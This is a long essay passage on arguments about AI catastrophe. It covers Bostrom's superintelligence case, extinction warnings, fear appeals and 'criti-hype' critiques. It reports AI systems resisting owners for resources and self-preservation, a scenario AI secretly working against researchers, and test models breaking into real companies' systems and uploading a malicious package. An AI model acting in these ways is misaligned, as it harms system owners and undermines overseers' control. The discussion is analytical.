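The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the fullest version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He had already written in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that superintelligence would be "the most important invention ever made". The book begins with gorillas, which are stronger than people. Their fate now depends more on us than on them because we have cleverer brains. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of the book, also titled *Superintelligence* (2014), our fate would similarly depend on what machines did if they became much cleverer than people.

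Bostrom then asks how fast this could happen. He treats the speed of an AI's improvement as the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of the next improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. Once the AI does most of the research itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. If *I* is its intelligence, *R* the recalcitrance and *c* a constant, then

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*/*R*

If *R* stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Good's explosion is roughly this case, or a faster one in which improvements also get easier.

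Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might have no goal except making paperclips. Staying in operation and acquiring resources would help it achieve nearly any goal, so it would have reasons to do both, and it would compete with people for those resources. This answers the question Wiener left open, since a machine could resist its owners without any natural desire for freedom.

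The last step in the argument is that the outcome could be permanent. The first superintelligence might gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough for complete world domination, and use it to prevent rivals from ever appearing. It could then end disease and poverty permanently if its goals suited people, but nobody could correct the mistake if they didn't. In a statement that the Oxford Martin School (2014) published with the book, Bostrom therefore called superintelligence "probably the last challenge we will ever face", whether people succeed or fail.

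### Objections to the argument

Many AI researchers were unconvinced. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reported in 2015 that prominent ones found Bostrom's views implausible, partly because AI could barely guide a robot to open a door. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a Frankenstein complex. The trouble robots had with doors in 2015 could not show what later machines would do.

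A better objection is that improvements may get harder. In Bostrom's equation, if *R* rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel out and intelligence grows only at a constant rate. Nobody can settle by logic whether this would happen, because it depends on how hard the remaining problems are. Good assumed that a machine able to design a better machine could keep doing so at an increasing rate, which doesn't follow.

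Even a brilliant machine would also have to wait for experiments to run, patients to enrol in trials and factories to order parts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and offered this as an alternative to both utopian and dystopian visions. But if AI could run the laboratories and factories as well, some of these delays would shrink.

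Danny Hillis, who had built supercomputers, told Joy over dinner that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy had already read a disturbing description of such a gradual change, written by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, and reprinted in a book by Kurzweil. In it, people hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, and they get used to each step, until turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". A slow change gives people more chances to correct mistakes, but they still have to notice the mistakes and want to correct them.

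An early lead might not last, either. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, and rivals can steal or copy software more easily than a uranium plant. Bostrom would reply that a few months could be enough during an intelligence explosion, so the claim about permanence depends largely on the claim about speed. The argument also leaves little room for an AI whose aims are partly right. Such an AI might bargain with people, or leave them much of what they value, without causing paradise or extinction.

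### From Bostrom's book to the extinction statement

When OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015, they wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and "equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society" if people built or used it wrongly. They concluded that the world needed a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Earlier that year, Sam Altman, one of the founders, had written to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. Holsten, the scientist in Wells's novel, reasoned in much the same way when he decided not to burn his papers.

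If the technology is coming anyway, it matters who builds it. But several groups can each decide that they are the most responsible builders, and the race between them then gives them all a reason to hurry. Musk, for example, helped found OpenAI and later started a rival.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories did not pause. The signatories, who included Musk, asked whether people should develop minds that might eventually replace them. They also said humanity could enjoy "a flourishing future with AI" if it planned properly.

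In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* lists Altman, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever among the signatories, all of whom had helped to build the technology. The statement does not describe a paradise, estimate the probability of extinction or propose a policy. People who disagreed about all three could therefore easily sign it, though these omissions also made it hard to say later what they had agreed to do.

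### Two endings and two essays

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, published the scenario *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, an American company's AI does more and more of the research on its successors until, in late 2027, researchers find evidence that it is working against them. A committee must then decide whether to slow down, and the scenario has an ending for each choice. In one, the company carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company goes back to a system whose reasoning people can read, and builds a safer superintelligence that brings great prosperity. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said they were not recommending the second ending as a plan.

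Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises of AGI keep attracting investment because they concern an undefined future, so nobody can verify them in the present. This criticism applies to a vague promise of a transformed civilisation, but much less to a scenario that describes particular abilities month by month, because its dates make it easier to check than most predictions about AI.

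In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that engineers grow modern AI through training instead of designing it piece by piece, and that training an AI to behave a certain way doesn't reliably give it the matching aim. They compare this to human evolution. Evolution favoured people who liked energy-rich food, but people later invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. They expect that a superintelligence with similarly strange preferences would use the world's resources for its own ends, and that people would die as a side effect. The philosopher William MacAskill objects that an AI's aims could differ somewhat from what people intended without the AI wanting to take over. He adds that AI developers, unlike evolution, can test their systems and deliberately change the training. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such tests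 would reveal what a superintelligence would do once it no longer had to obey.

Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has described the two outcomes in separate essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he predicted that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He did not expect an instant transformation, because experiments, data and human institutions would still limit the machines. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he described dangers including AI that escapes control, terrorists with biological weapons and governments that use AI to seize power. The essay opens with a scene from Carl Sagan's *Contact* about surviving a "technological adolescence". Joy had quoted a similar passage by Sagan 26 years earlier, and Amodei took the heading for his section on terrorists from Joy's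 essay.

In 2024 Axios reported Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI could destroy humanity. If it didn't, he said, things would go "not just fine" but "really, really great". He thus expected one of the two extremes, although his essay on AI's benefits gives several reasons why progress might be slower and patchier. Axios also quoted Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who spoke instead of misinformation, lost jobs, bias and invasions of privacy.

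### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This request was more limited than the 2023 letter's call for an immediate pause, but it came from people inside the companies.

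In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". He wrote on X that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". His post reached 142 million views in about a day and a half, according to a later edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The post is quoted here from *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* by the media scholar Serazio (2026), who thinks such warnings also help companies sell AI.

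Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the odds of this in the next decade at over 10 per cent. A new employee who has just resigned may know little about a company's plans, so Hubinger's agreement is better evidence that senior researchers hold such views. It is much weaker evidence that his estimate is right. No one can calculate the risk from past cases, and humanity's survival to 2036 would be consistent with a risk of either 10 per cent or zero.

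Politicians in Washington reacted quickly. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Ted Cruz, a Republican who is keen to beat China at AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his proposal for an AI kill switch. Amodei called for a slowdown the same month and proposed legislation in November. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the September call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). All four were still running companies competing to build the technology.

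### What AI researchers expect

Prominent people may not be typical of their field. In the autumn of 2023, before most of the events just described, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked the researchers to assume that machines would eventually be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability was 10 per cent for the best outcome and 5 per cent for the worst.

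These researchers took both extremes seriously, but most of them put most of the probability in between. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Between 38 and 51 per cent gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on how the question was worded. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and people who are skilled at building AI aren't necessarily skilled at forecasting its effects on civilisation.

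In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists and AI company staff, how important AI would be by 2040. The median answer was that it would rank with the most important technologies of a century, such as electricity or the car, so a typical respondent expected neither a trivial effect nor the end of history. The question was about the size of AI's effects, not extinction, so the answers don't update the 2023 figures.

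### Uniting the world, with or without its consent

In 1945 campaigners hoped that fear of the bomb would persuade nations to unite, but in some predictions about AI, nobody has to persuade them. The first superintelligence, or whoever controls it, might impose what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with a single highest decision-maker. In the happier ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs arrange a coup that brings down the Chinese government, and countries join a world government with United Nations branding but "obvious US control". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hoped that a coalition of democracies could use its lead in AI to gain a lasting advantage, then offer other countries the benefits in return for cooperation. These futures are closer to Russell's world government by force than to Tennyson's federation, and people who lost their say in them might not consider the outcome good.

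Others have revived the idea of international control. In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, oversee work on superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that puts large collections of AI chips under international monitoring. Both proposals treat computing power roughly as the planners of 1946 treated uranium. But those planners wanted international ownership, while OpenAI proposed to keep building the technology itself, under inspection.

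On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He was asking states to cooperate, not to merge. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies had signed two weeks earlier, is even more modest. Its signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

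Shared alerts are more like the rules of the International Telegraph Union than a world parliament. Like those rules, they could be useful because states can agree to them without giving up much. The union's rules worked because a country that ignored them could not easily send telegrams abroad. The Paris Call lacks that incentive, since countries and companies can ignore it and still build AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

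## How does a prediction of catastrophe argue for a technology's importance?

The researchers and executives who signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023 warned about AI by placing its risk beside pandemics and nuclear war, which ranked it above nearly everything else that competes for a government's attention. Many predictions of catastrophe include a ranking like this. The argument is that a technology that could destroy the world must be extremely powerful, so it matters more than other things and deserves money, attention and special authority for the people who understand it.

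Speakers rarely spell out this reasoning, so listeners can easily accept the conclusion without checking the steps. Parts of the reasoning are sound, but each step needs support beyond the prediction of catastrophe.

### From danger to authority

Anything that could destroy the world is powerful in the sense that it can have enormous effects. But people also call a machine powerful when it can do difficult and useful things, and destructive power doesn't imply this, because destroying things is usually easier than making them. The smallpox virus killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century but wasn't useful for anything. David Lilienthal came to think he had been wrong to assume that a discovery as terrible as atomic energy must also have some great benefit.

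Whether a prediction of AI catastrophe implies that AI will be highly capable depends on how the disaster would happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligence to outwit all of humanity, and such a machine could presumably also design medicines. Anyone who believes their warning should therefore expect AI to become extraordinarily capable. But a mediocre program could also cause a nuclear war if a government connected it to its missiles and trusted it too much. Someone can fear that accident and still think the program works badly. Neither prediction shows that the AI on sale today is any good.

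The priority a powerful technology deserves also depends on how likely the disaster is and whether anyone can prevent it. A large asteroid could end civilisation, but astronomers have found most of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide and don't expect any of these to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Governments can therefore sensibly spend far less on asteroids than on flu. If an asteroid were certain to hit and nothing could stop it, the impact would be extremely important but still a poor reason to fund an asteroid programme.

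The claim to authority needs the most support, because the importance of a problem doesn't show who should be in charge of it. MIRI and OpenAI have both warned about superintelligence, but MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building it, while OpenAI proposed to keep building under inspection. Someone else could accept the same warning but prefer a public agency. The interwar planners who wanted to govern the world's aircraft didn't justify their claim to authority when, as Zaidi observed, they promoted themselves as the experts needed for the new machines. A group that wants authority has to show that it can reduce the danger better than the alternatives, and that other people could stop it if it began to fail.

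### Why steering looks so valuable

Predicting two extremes supports a claim to authority better than predicting one, and an invented example shows why. Suppose that a new machine has a 1 per cent chance of producing a paradise worth +10,000 and a 1 per cent chance of causing ruin worth −10,000. In the other 98 per cent of cases it makes little difference and is worth 0, and so is not building it. The expected value of building the machine is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its probability:

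0.01 × 10,000 + 0.98 × 0 + 0.01 × (−10,000) = 0

The extremes cancel, so the prediction gives no reason either to build the machine or to leave it alone. Now suppose that some experts can move one percentage point of probability from ruin to paradise. Paradise then has a 2 per cent chance and ruin has none, and the expected value rises to

0.02 × 10,000 = 200

Half of this gain comes from avoiding ruin and half from the extra chance of paradise. If the speaker had predicted only paradise, the experts could only have moved a point from the ordinary outcome to paradise, for a gain of 100. Adding the threat of ruin lowers the machine's expected value from 100 to 0 but doubles the value of the experts who steer it. The speaker can double their value again without new evidence by describing both outcomes as twice as extreme. Building the machine is then still worth nothing, but steering it is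 worth 400.

Focusing on the extremes can also hide other useful work. The ordinary outcome is so likely that improving it by about 204, roughly a fiftieth of the way to paradise, would also add 200 to the expected value. The people who did this would do as much good as the experts, but a speaker who mentions only paradise and ruin gives no reason to hire them.

The calculation assumes that the experts know which way to steer. If they have a 60 per cent chance of moving the outcome from ruin to paradise and a 40 per cent chance of moving it from paradise to ruin, the expected gain falls from 200 to 40. At even odds it is zero, and at worse odds the world would be better off without them. High stakes are a reason to choose experts carefully, but they are not evidence that the experts who have volunteered are competent.

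Someone who thinks ruin is worse than paradise is good will also get a different answer about whether to build the machine. If ruin is worth −20,000, the machine has an expected value of −100, and it would be better not to build it. A speaker can avoid this conclusion by arguing that somebody will build it anyway, as Sam Altman did when he wrote to Elon Musk in 2015. If that is true, nobody can choose a world without the machine, and the only question left is how to steer it.

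### Questions that take the power for granted

A listener who hears that AI will destroy the world can answer that it isn't powerful enough. That answer is harder to give when the question is whether AI will save the world or destroy it, because choosing either one means accepting that AI has that much power. Philosophers of language call an assumption built into a question this way a presupposition. Someone who answers yes or no to "Have you stopped smoking?" likewise admits to having smoked.

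A debate between an optimist and a pessimist can also make a technology seem important, because it leaves out people who expect the technology to be fairly ordinary. When Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a normal technology, they had to disagree with both the utopians and the people predicting doom.

A choice between two extremes may also be a false dilemma, an argument that offers two options as if there were no others. Bernard Baruch asked the United Nations to choose between world peace and world destruction, but governments ended up with armed deterrence, which was neither. Such arguments are usually logical, since people should take the other option if there are only two and one is unbearable. Their weak point is the claim that there are only two. Nick Bostrom supported that claim by giving reasons why a superintelligence's early lead might become permanent, but a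 slogan such as "unite or perish" is too short to include reasons. Most of the AI researchers whom Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 put most of the probability on outcomes between the extremes.

A deadline discourages people from looking for other options. Sometimes it should, because a week is too long to spend comparing proposals when a dam is about to burst. But a deadline also leaves people less time to check whether the danger is real.

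Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for promises of a transformed civilisation with no fixed date. He thinks such promises let the promoters of AGI create urgency without the risk of missing a deadline. Deep hype can outlast ordinary hype because AGI always seems close enough to need money now and far enough away to excuse its absence. He adds that presenting AGI as both salvation and apocalypse makes it seem "urgent and unavoidable", whether or not anyone can build it.

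Belsunces Gonçalves's evidence about dates is mixed. Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean 2030 or 2038 and fits his description well. But Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, estimated in 2011 that there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, and his colleague Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030. Their dates differ by only two years, although they made the forecasts fourteen years apart. In 2025 Belsunces Gonçalves also described AGI as perpetually just beyond reach, but by September 2026 the head of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI were saying that it had arrived. They could say so partly because the term has no settled meaning, which supports his complaint about vagueness.

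People who describe a danger in detail show that they understand it, so others turn to them for advice. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that talk of existential risk lets technology leaders appear as "ethical guards" of the future. One of his examples is Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers people a digital identity for a world full of AI, so the same entrepreneur supplies both the problem and a remedy. Listeners have reason to be suspicious, but people who build a machine often know best how it might fail. They deserve to be heard on that, though their knowledge doesn't entitle them to decide whether everyone else should run the risk.

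### Words with two meanings

Listeners judge a machine's power partly by the words people use for it. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that many terms in AI have both a narrow technical meaning and a grander everyday one. In everyday use, an agent has aims and thinks about how to achieve them, while an "agentic" AI system, as they describe it, is a loop in which a program generates text, calls other software, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. "Alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and people, but researchers usually use it to mean something narrower, such as how well a system has learned people's preferences from examples.

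LaCroix and colleagues coined "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using such a term to evoke its grand meaning while keeping the option to retreat to the narrow one. A company could tell investors that its model reasons, and tell a critic that "reasoning" only means writing text before the answer. LaCroix and colleagues stress that nobody has to intend the effect. An engineer may use a term with other engineers, and a journalist may then repeat it to readers who know only the everyday meaning.

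People have made large claims for AI since the field began. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, partly to attract money for a summer workshop and partly to distinguish his approach from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. Three years later *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early learning machine, to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". At that point the perceptron had learned to distinguish cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

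Ambiguous words can strengthen the argument from danger to importance when they make a technology sound both frightening and impressive. If a company reports that its model was "scheming" in a test, people may picture a cunning mind, which makes the model seem both more dangerous and more intelligent. But narrow descriptions can mislead too. Saying that a system only generates text describes how it works but doesn't establish what it can't do. A loop that calls other software can delete a company's files whether or not it counts as an agent, and Wiener's bottle factory could bankrupt its owner without having a mind.

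### Awe without an argument

People can also come to feel that a machine is important without reasoning about it. The philosopher Edmund Burke argued in 1757 that terror is a source of the sublime, which he thought was the strongest emotion the mind can feel, and that danger can be delightful from a safe distance. In *The Machine in the Garden* (1964), Leo Marx, a historian of American culture, described how nineteenth-century Americans came to feel about steam engines as they had felt about mountains and storms. He called the way they talked about such machines the rhetoric of the technological sublime. In *American Technological Sublime* (1994), the historian David Nye traced this feeling through railways, dams, electric lighting, the atomic bomb and the moon rockets. Nye argued that such spectacles helped to unite Americans, who could share the awe whatever else divided them. The bomb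 is hard to fit into Burke's account, because he thought danger was delightful only from a safe distance, and a nuclear war might leave nowhere safe.

*The Mythos of the Electronic Revolution* (Carey and Quirk, 1970) examines what happened to such hopes when the machines disappointed people. Its main example is the economist Henry Charles Carey, who expected in 1848 that industry would make America rich without the wage slavery and ruined landscapes of Britain. This didn't happen, and in his last book he moved his hope to electricity, comparing society to a "great electric battery" to which each person contributes a pair of plates. Carey and Quirk call this rhetoric the electrical sublime. Its enthusiasts expected electricity to move industry out of the big cities and into small workshops and villages. But businessmen were meanwhile building new empires "behind the mask of an electrical mystique",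 as Carey and Quirk write in the version of their essay in James Carey's book *Communication as Culture*.

Some writers tried to counter enthusiasm for technology by portraying it as a disaster. In Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court*, Hank Morgan puts up an electric fence to protect himself, and it traps him. Carey and Quirk dismiss this as a "purely literary strategy", and reformers were soon publishing electrical utopias again. A novelist who foresees ruin agrees with the enthusiasts that technology will determine society's future, while Carey and Quirk are more interested in who controlled the patents and the power stations.

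This history counts against what people expected electricity to do, but not against how important they thought it was. Electricity did change work, homes and war enormously, though not in the way Henry Charles Carey had hoped. In *The Digital Sublime* (2004), Vincent Mosco, a sociologist of communication, argued that technologies such as the telephone and the computer change society most once they have stopped inspiring awe and become banal. If he is right, awe is a poor guide to importance. In the 1980s, for example, politicians and the press talked a great deal about industrial robots but hardly noticed programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery, which arguably did more to automate production.

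### How promises become obligations

Sociologists have studied how forecasts affect behavior long before anyone knows whether they are true. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a collection of this research. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) point out that expectations are especially important before a technology has shown any practical use, when its backers still have to keep investors interested.

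The field's central idea, that promises turn into requirements, comes from Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993). An engineer announces that something is possible. Other people conclude that somebody is bound to do it and that they must not be left behind. Funders then set targets and pay for the work, and researchers get what Van Lente and Arie Rip later called a protected space, where their promises meet fewer challenges. The researchers then have to deliver what began as a suggestion, and anyone who proposes stopping seems to be proposing failure.

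One of Van Lente's cases is the worldwide race for high-definition television. Japan's public broadcaster had developed an analogue system. In 1986 European governments refused to accept it as the world standard and backed their own companies to build a rival. Once everybody believed that sharper pictures were coming, not having a system of their own looked like giving up. Europe abandoned its analogue system in 1993, by which time American engineers had shown that a digital one would work better. High-definition television did arrive as promised, but the Europeans had felt obliged to act on that promise and spent years on a system they ended up abandoning.

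A warning about a technology can make developing it seem necessary in much the same way. OpenAI's founders thought that AI might do great damage and concluded that the world needed a leading research institution to develop it well. To stay in the lead, the company then needed ever larger models and a great deal of money to train them. Joly and Le Renard (2021) write that promises about a new technology can make it appear "as a necessity", and in OpenAI's case a predicted danger helped to do this.

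But promises and warnings oblige different people. A company that promises a cure by 2030 has to produce one or explain the delay. Someone who warns of a catastrophe mostly puts the obligation on his listeners, who will be blamed if they ignore him and he turns out to be right. If nothing happens, he can say, sometimes correctly, that their precautions worked. There may also be no one to hold to account. Nerlich (2017) observes that sociologists often write about the "promise" of a technology when nobody has actually promised anything, and people talk about the danger of AI in the same impersonal way. Companies that warn about AI do sometimes bind themselves, for example by publishing tests that a model must pass before they release it. Outsiders can then check whether the company kept to the tests or quietly rewrote them.

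### When fear moves people

The atomic scientists of 1946 assumed that frightened people would support international control. Psychologists have since run many experiments on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat. In 1965 Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The more frightening booklets made students more likely to say they wanted a vaccination, but not more likely to get one. Students were more likely to get vaccinated if they were also given a campus map with the health centre marked on it and advice on planning a visit. About 28 per cent of these students went for the injection, compared with 3 per cent of those without the map and advice. Yet the map and advice had no effect on students who had read nothing about the danger, so some fear seems to have been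 necessary.

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, argued in 1992 that people who feel threatened ask themselves whether a response would work and whether they could carry it out. They try to control the danger if they answer yes to both, and otherwise try to control their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

The University of Waterloo's course text *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* compares two reviews of the evidence. Both found that fear works better when people also see an effective response, but they disagree about how necessary that response is. One, from 2013, covered only six studies and found that a greater threat had an effect only when people felt able to act, and even then the effect was limited. The other covered 127 studies and concluded that fear appeals generally work, especially when they include a statement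 that people can do something effective. The smaller review had stricter criteria for including experiments and looked at people's behavior, while much of the larger one concerns their attitudes and intentions.

This may help explain what happened to the atomic scientists' campaign. An ordinary American could do little to bring about international control, particularly once the Soviet Union had rejected the American plan, but could easily support a larger arsenal. It also suggests that two-sided predictions have an advantage over plain forecasts of doom, because telling people they can still reach paradise if they act now gives them a way out along with the threat. But most of the experiments concern vaccinations, smoking and similar matters, where one person can act alone, and they may be a poor guide to arms control or AI policy. They also measure whether people believe a response will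 work, rather than whether it does, so a persuasive speaker could use the same method to promote a useless one.

### True warnings take the same form

A prediction of catastrophe can be an argument for giving authority to the people who make it and still be true, because every true warning of great danger has the same form. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Leo Szilard had largely drafted. It warned that uranium might make possible "extremely powerful bombs of a new type", and hinted that Germany might be working on them. It suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium and help to find money for experiments. Physicists stood to gain influence and money from these proposals, but the warning about the bomb was right. Germany was less of a threat than the physicists thought, since its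 scientists never came close to building a bomb. The United States, which the letter had warned, built it instead.

A critic who has identified the argument in someone's warning therefore still has to examine the danger itself, and can also ask how far the remedy depends on trusting the person who gave the warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The warning made them important, and manufacturers attacked it for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a much larger loss than anyone had predicted. Two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases, which they could do without giving chemists any authority.

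## Are warnings of extinction a way of selling AI?

Manufacturers of chlorofluorocarbons attacked the chemists who warned about the ozone layer, but at several AI companies, executives and researchers themselves say that AI might kill everyone. Some critics think these warnings work as advertising, because people will assume that a product that could end the world is impressive. The critics often call this "criti-hype", a term from the historian Lee Vinsel.

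In 2021 Vinsel defined "criti-hype" as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", in a passage Belshaw quotes in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Vinsel was complaining about writers who keep a promoter's picture of extraordinary change but replace the benefits with dangers. He wrote that they seem to take press releases from start-ups and "cover them with hellscapes".

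His first targets were critics rather than companies, including academics who, since the 1990s, had won grants to study the risks of one emerging technology after another, and uncritical journalists. Vice's podcast episode about criti-hype, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, gives social media, biogenetics and AI as examples. In discussing social media, Belshaw mentions the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps trying to sell to investors, meaning the claim that Meta's technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Facebook controls its users' minds is repeating, with disapproval, what Meta would like advertisers to believe.

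According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained in 2024 that researchers who worry about harm prefer to study fashionable technologies that few people use yet and that aren't hurting anyone. That objection is much weaker for AI now that about half of American adults use it.

Critics of AI have since applied the word "criti-hype" to the companies selling it. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour writes that an industry announcing that its own product could wipe out humanity is exactly what the word means. This stretches Vinsel's definition, because an academic who repeats a start-up's claims may just be credulous, whereas a company that warns about its own product knows more than its audience and has something to sell.

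Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, make a similar argument in *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that "boosters" and "doomers" share the mistaken belief that an immensely powerful AI is inevitable. Marx argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue AI attract the press and impress investors. Serazio sums up the sales pitch: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball blames an industry that has set the terms of the debate for years.

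These critics make as many as three separate claims: that companies exaggerate AI's power, that they gain from the warnings, and that they give the warnings for that reason. The second can be true even if the other two are false. For example, a mountain guide who says a route is deadly may be right and sincere, and still get hired because of the warning.

Some critics distinguish the effect of the warnings from the motives behind them. Seymour doesn't doubt that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the two Anthropic researchers whose warnings caused so much alarm in September 2026, spoke in good faith. Serazio thinks their warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". Ball suspects that technology leaders have come to believe their own myth. Of the articles from that autumn, only Marx's has a title that plainly asserts a motive, though editors often write titles.

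### What AI could do by late 2026

Whether a company is exaggerating AI's power depends on which ability it is describing. Nobody can reasonably say that AI's ability in mathematics is exaggerated. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Alpöge guided the approach, and the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Anyone with a large enough computer can check the proof without trusting Anthropic, so it is much better evidence of AI's ability than a press release.

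AI can also break into computers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems outside the company during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

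Marx's article puts "rogue" and "escaping" in quotation marks when it refers to such stories. The scepticism about "escaping" is fair in the Anthropic cases, because the testers had left the models a way out and the models were carrying out their assigned tasks. But the computers the models broke into were real and belonged to other people. The incidents are good evidence that the models were skilled and that the companies controlled them badly.

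A critic can accept both the proof and the break-ins and still think that companies exaggerate what will come next, since neither shows that AI could cause human extinction. Seymour does something like this by questioning whether an AI can have goals at all. He writes that a language model is a fixed function that runs whenever somebody uses it, and that it has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may find it convenient to describe its regular behaviour as a goal, but he thinks they are wrong to treat this description as a real cause, which could then produce further goals such as self-preservation.

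But a machine can do harm without wanting anything. Wiener's bottle factory could ruin its owner this way, and a model that breaks into computers can harm the computers' owners. An agentic system also stores results from one run to the next, which gives it some of the persistence that Seymour says a model lacks. His argument is more useful against the further claim that a model that pursues a task would also resist being switched off. Anthropic's four cases don't settle whether it would, because the models were pursuing tasks that people had given them.

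People disagree partly because they are judging different AI models. Axios describes a typical manager who uses AI as a search engine and to improve emails, and an Anthropic employee who spends all day with models that the public hasn't seen. The laboratories work with new models for weeks before releasing them, so their staff may be warning about real progress that looks like hype to outsiders. *AI*, a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026), relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, which found that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable models. Such a claim is also ideal for hype, because customers can't try an unreleased model and find it disappointing.

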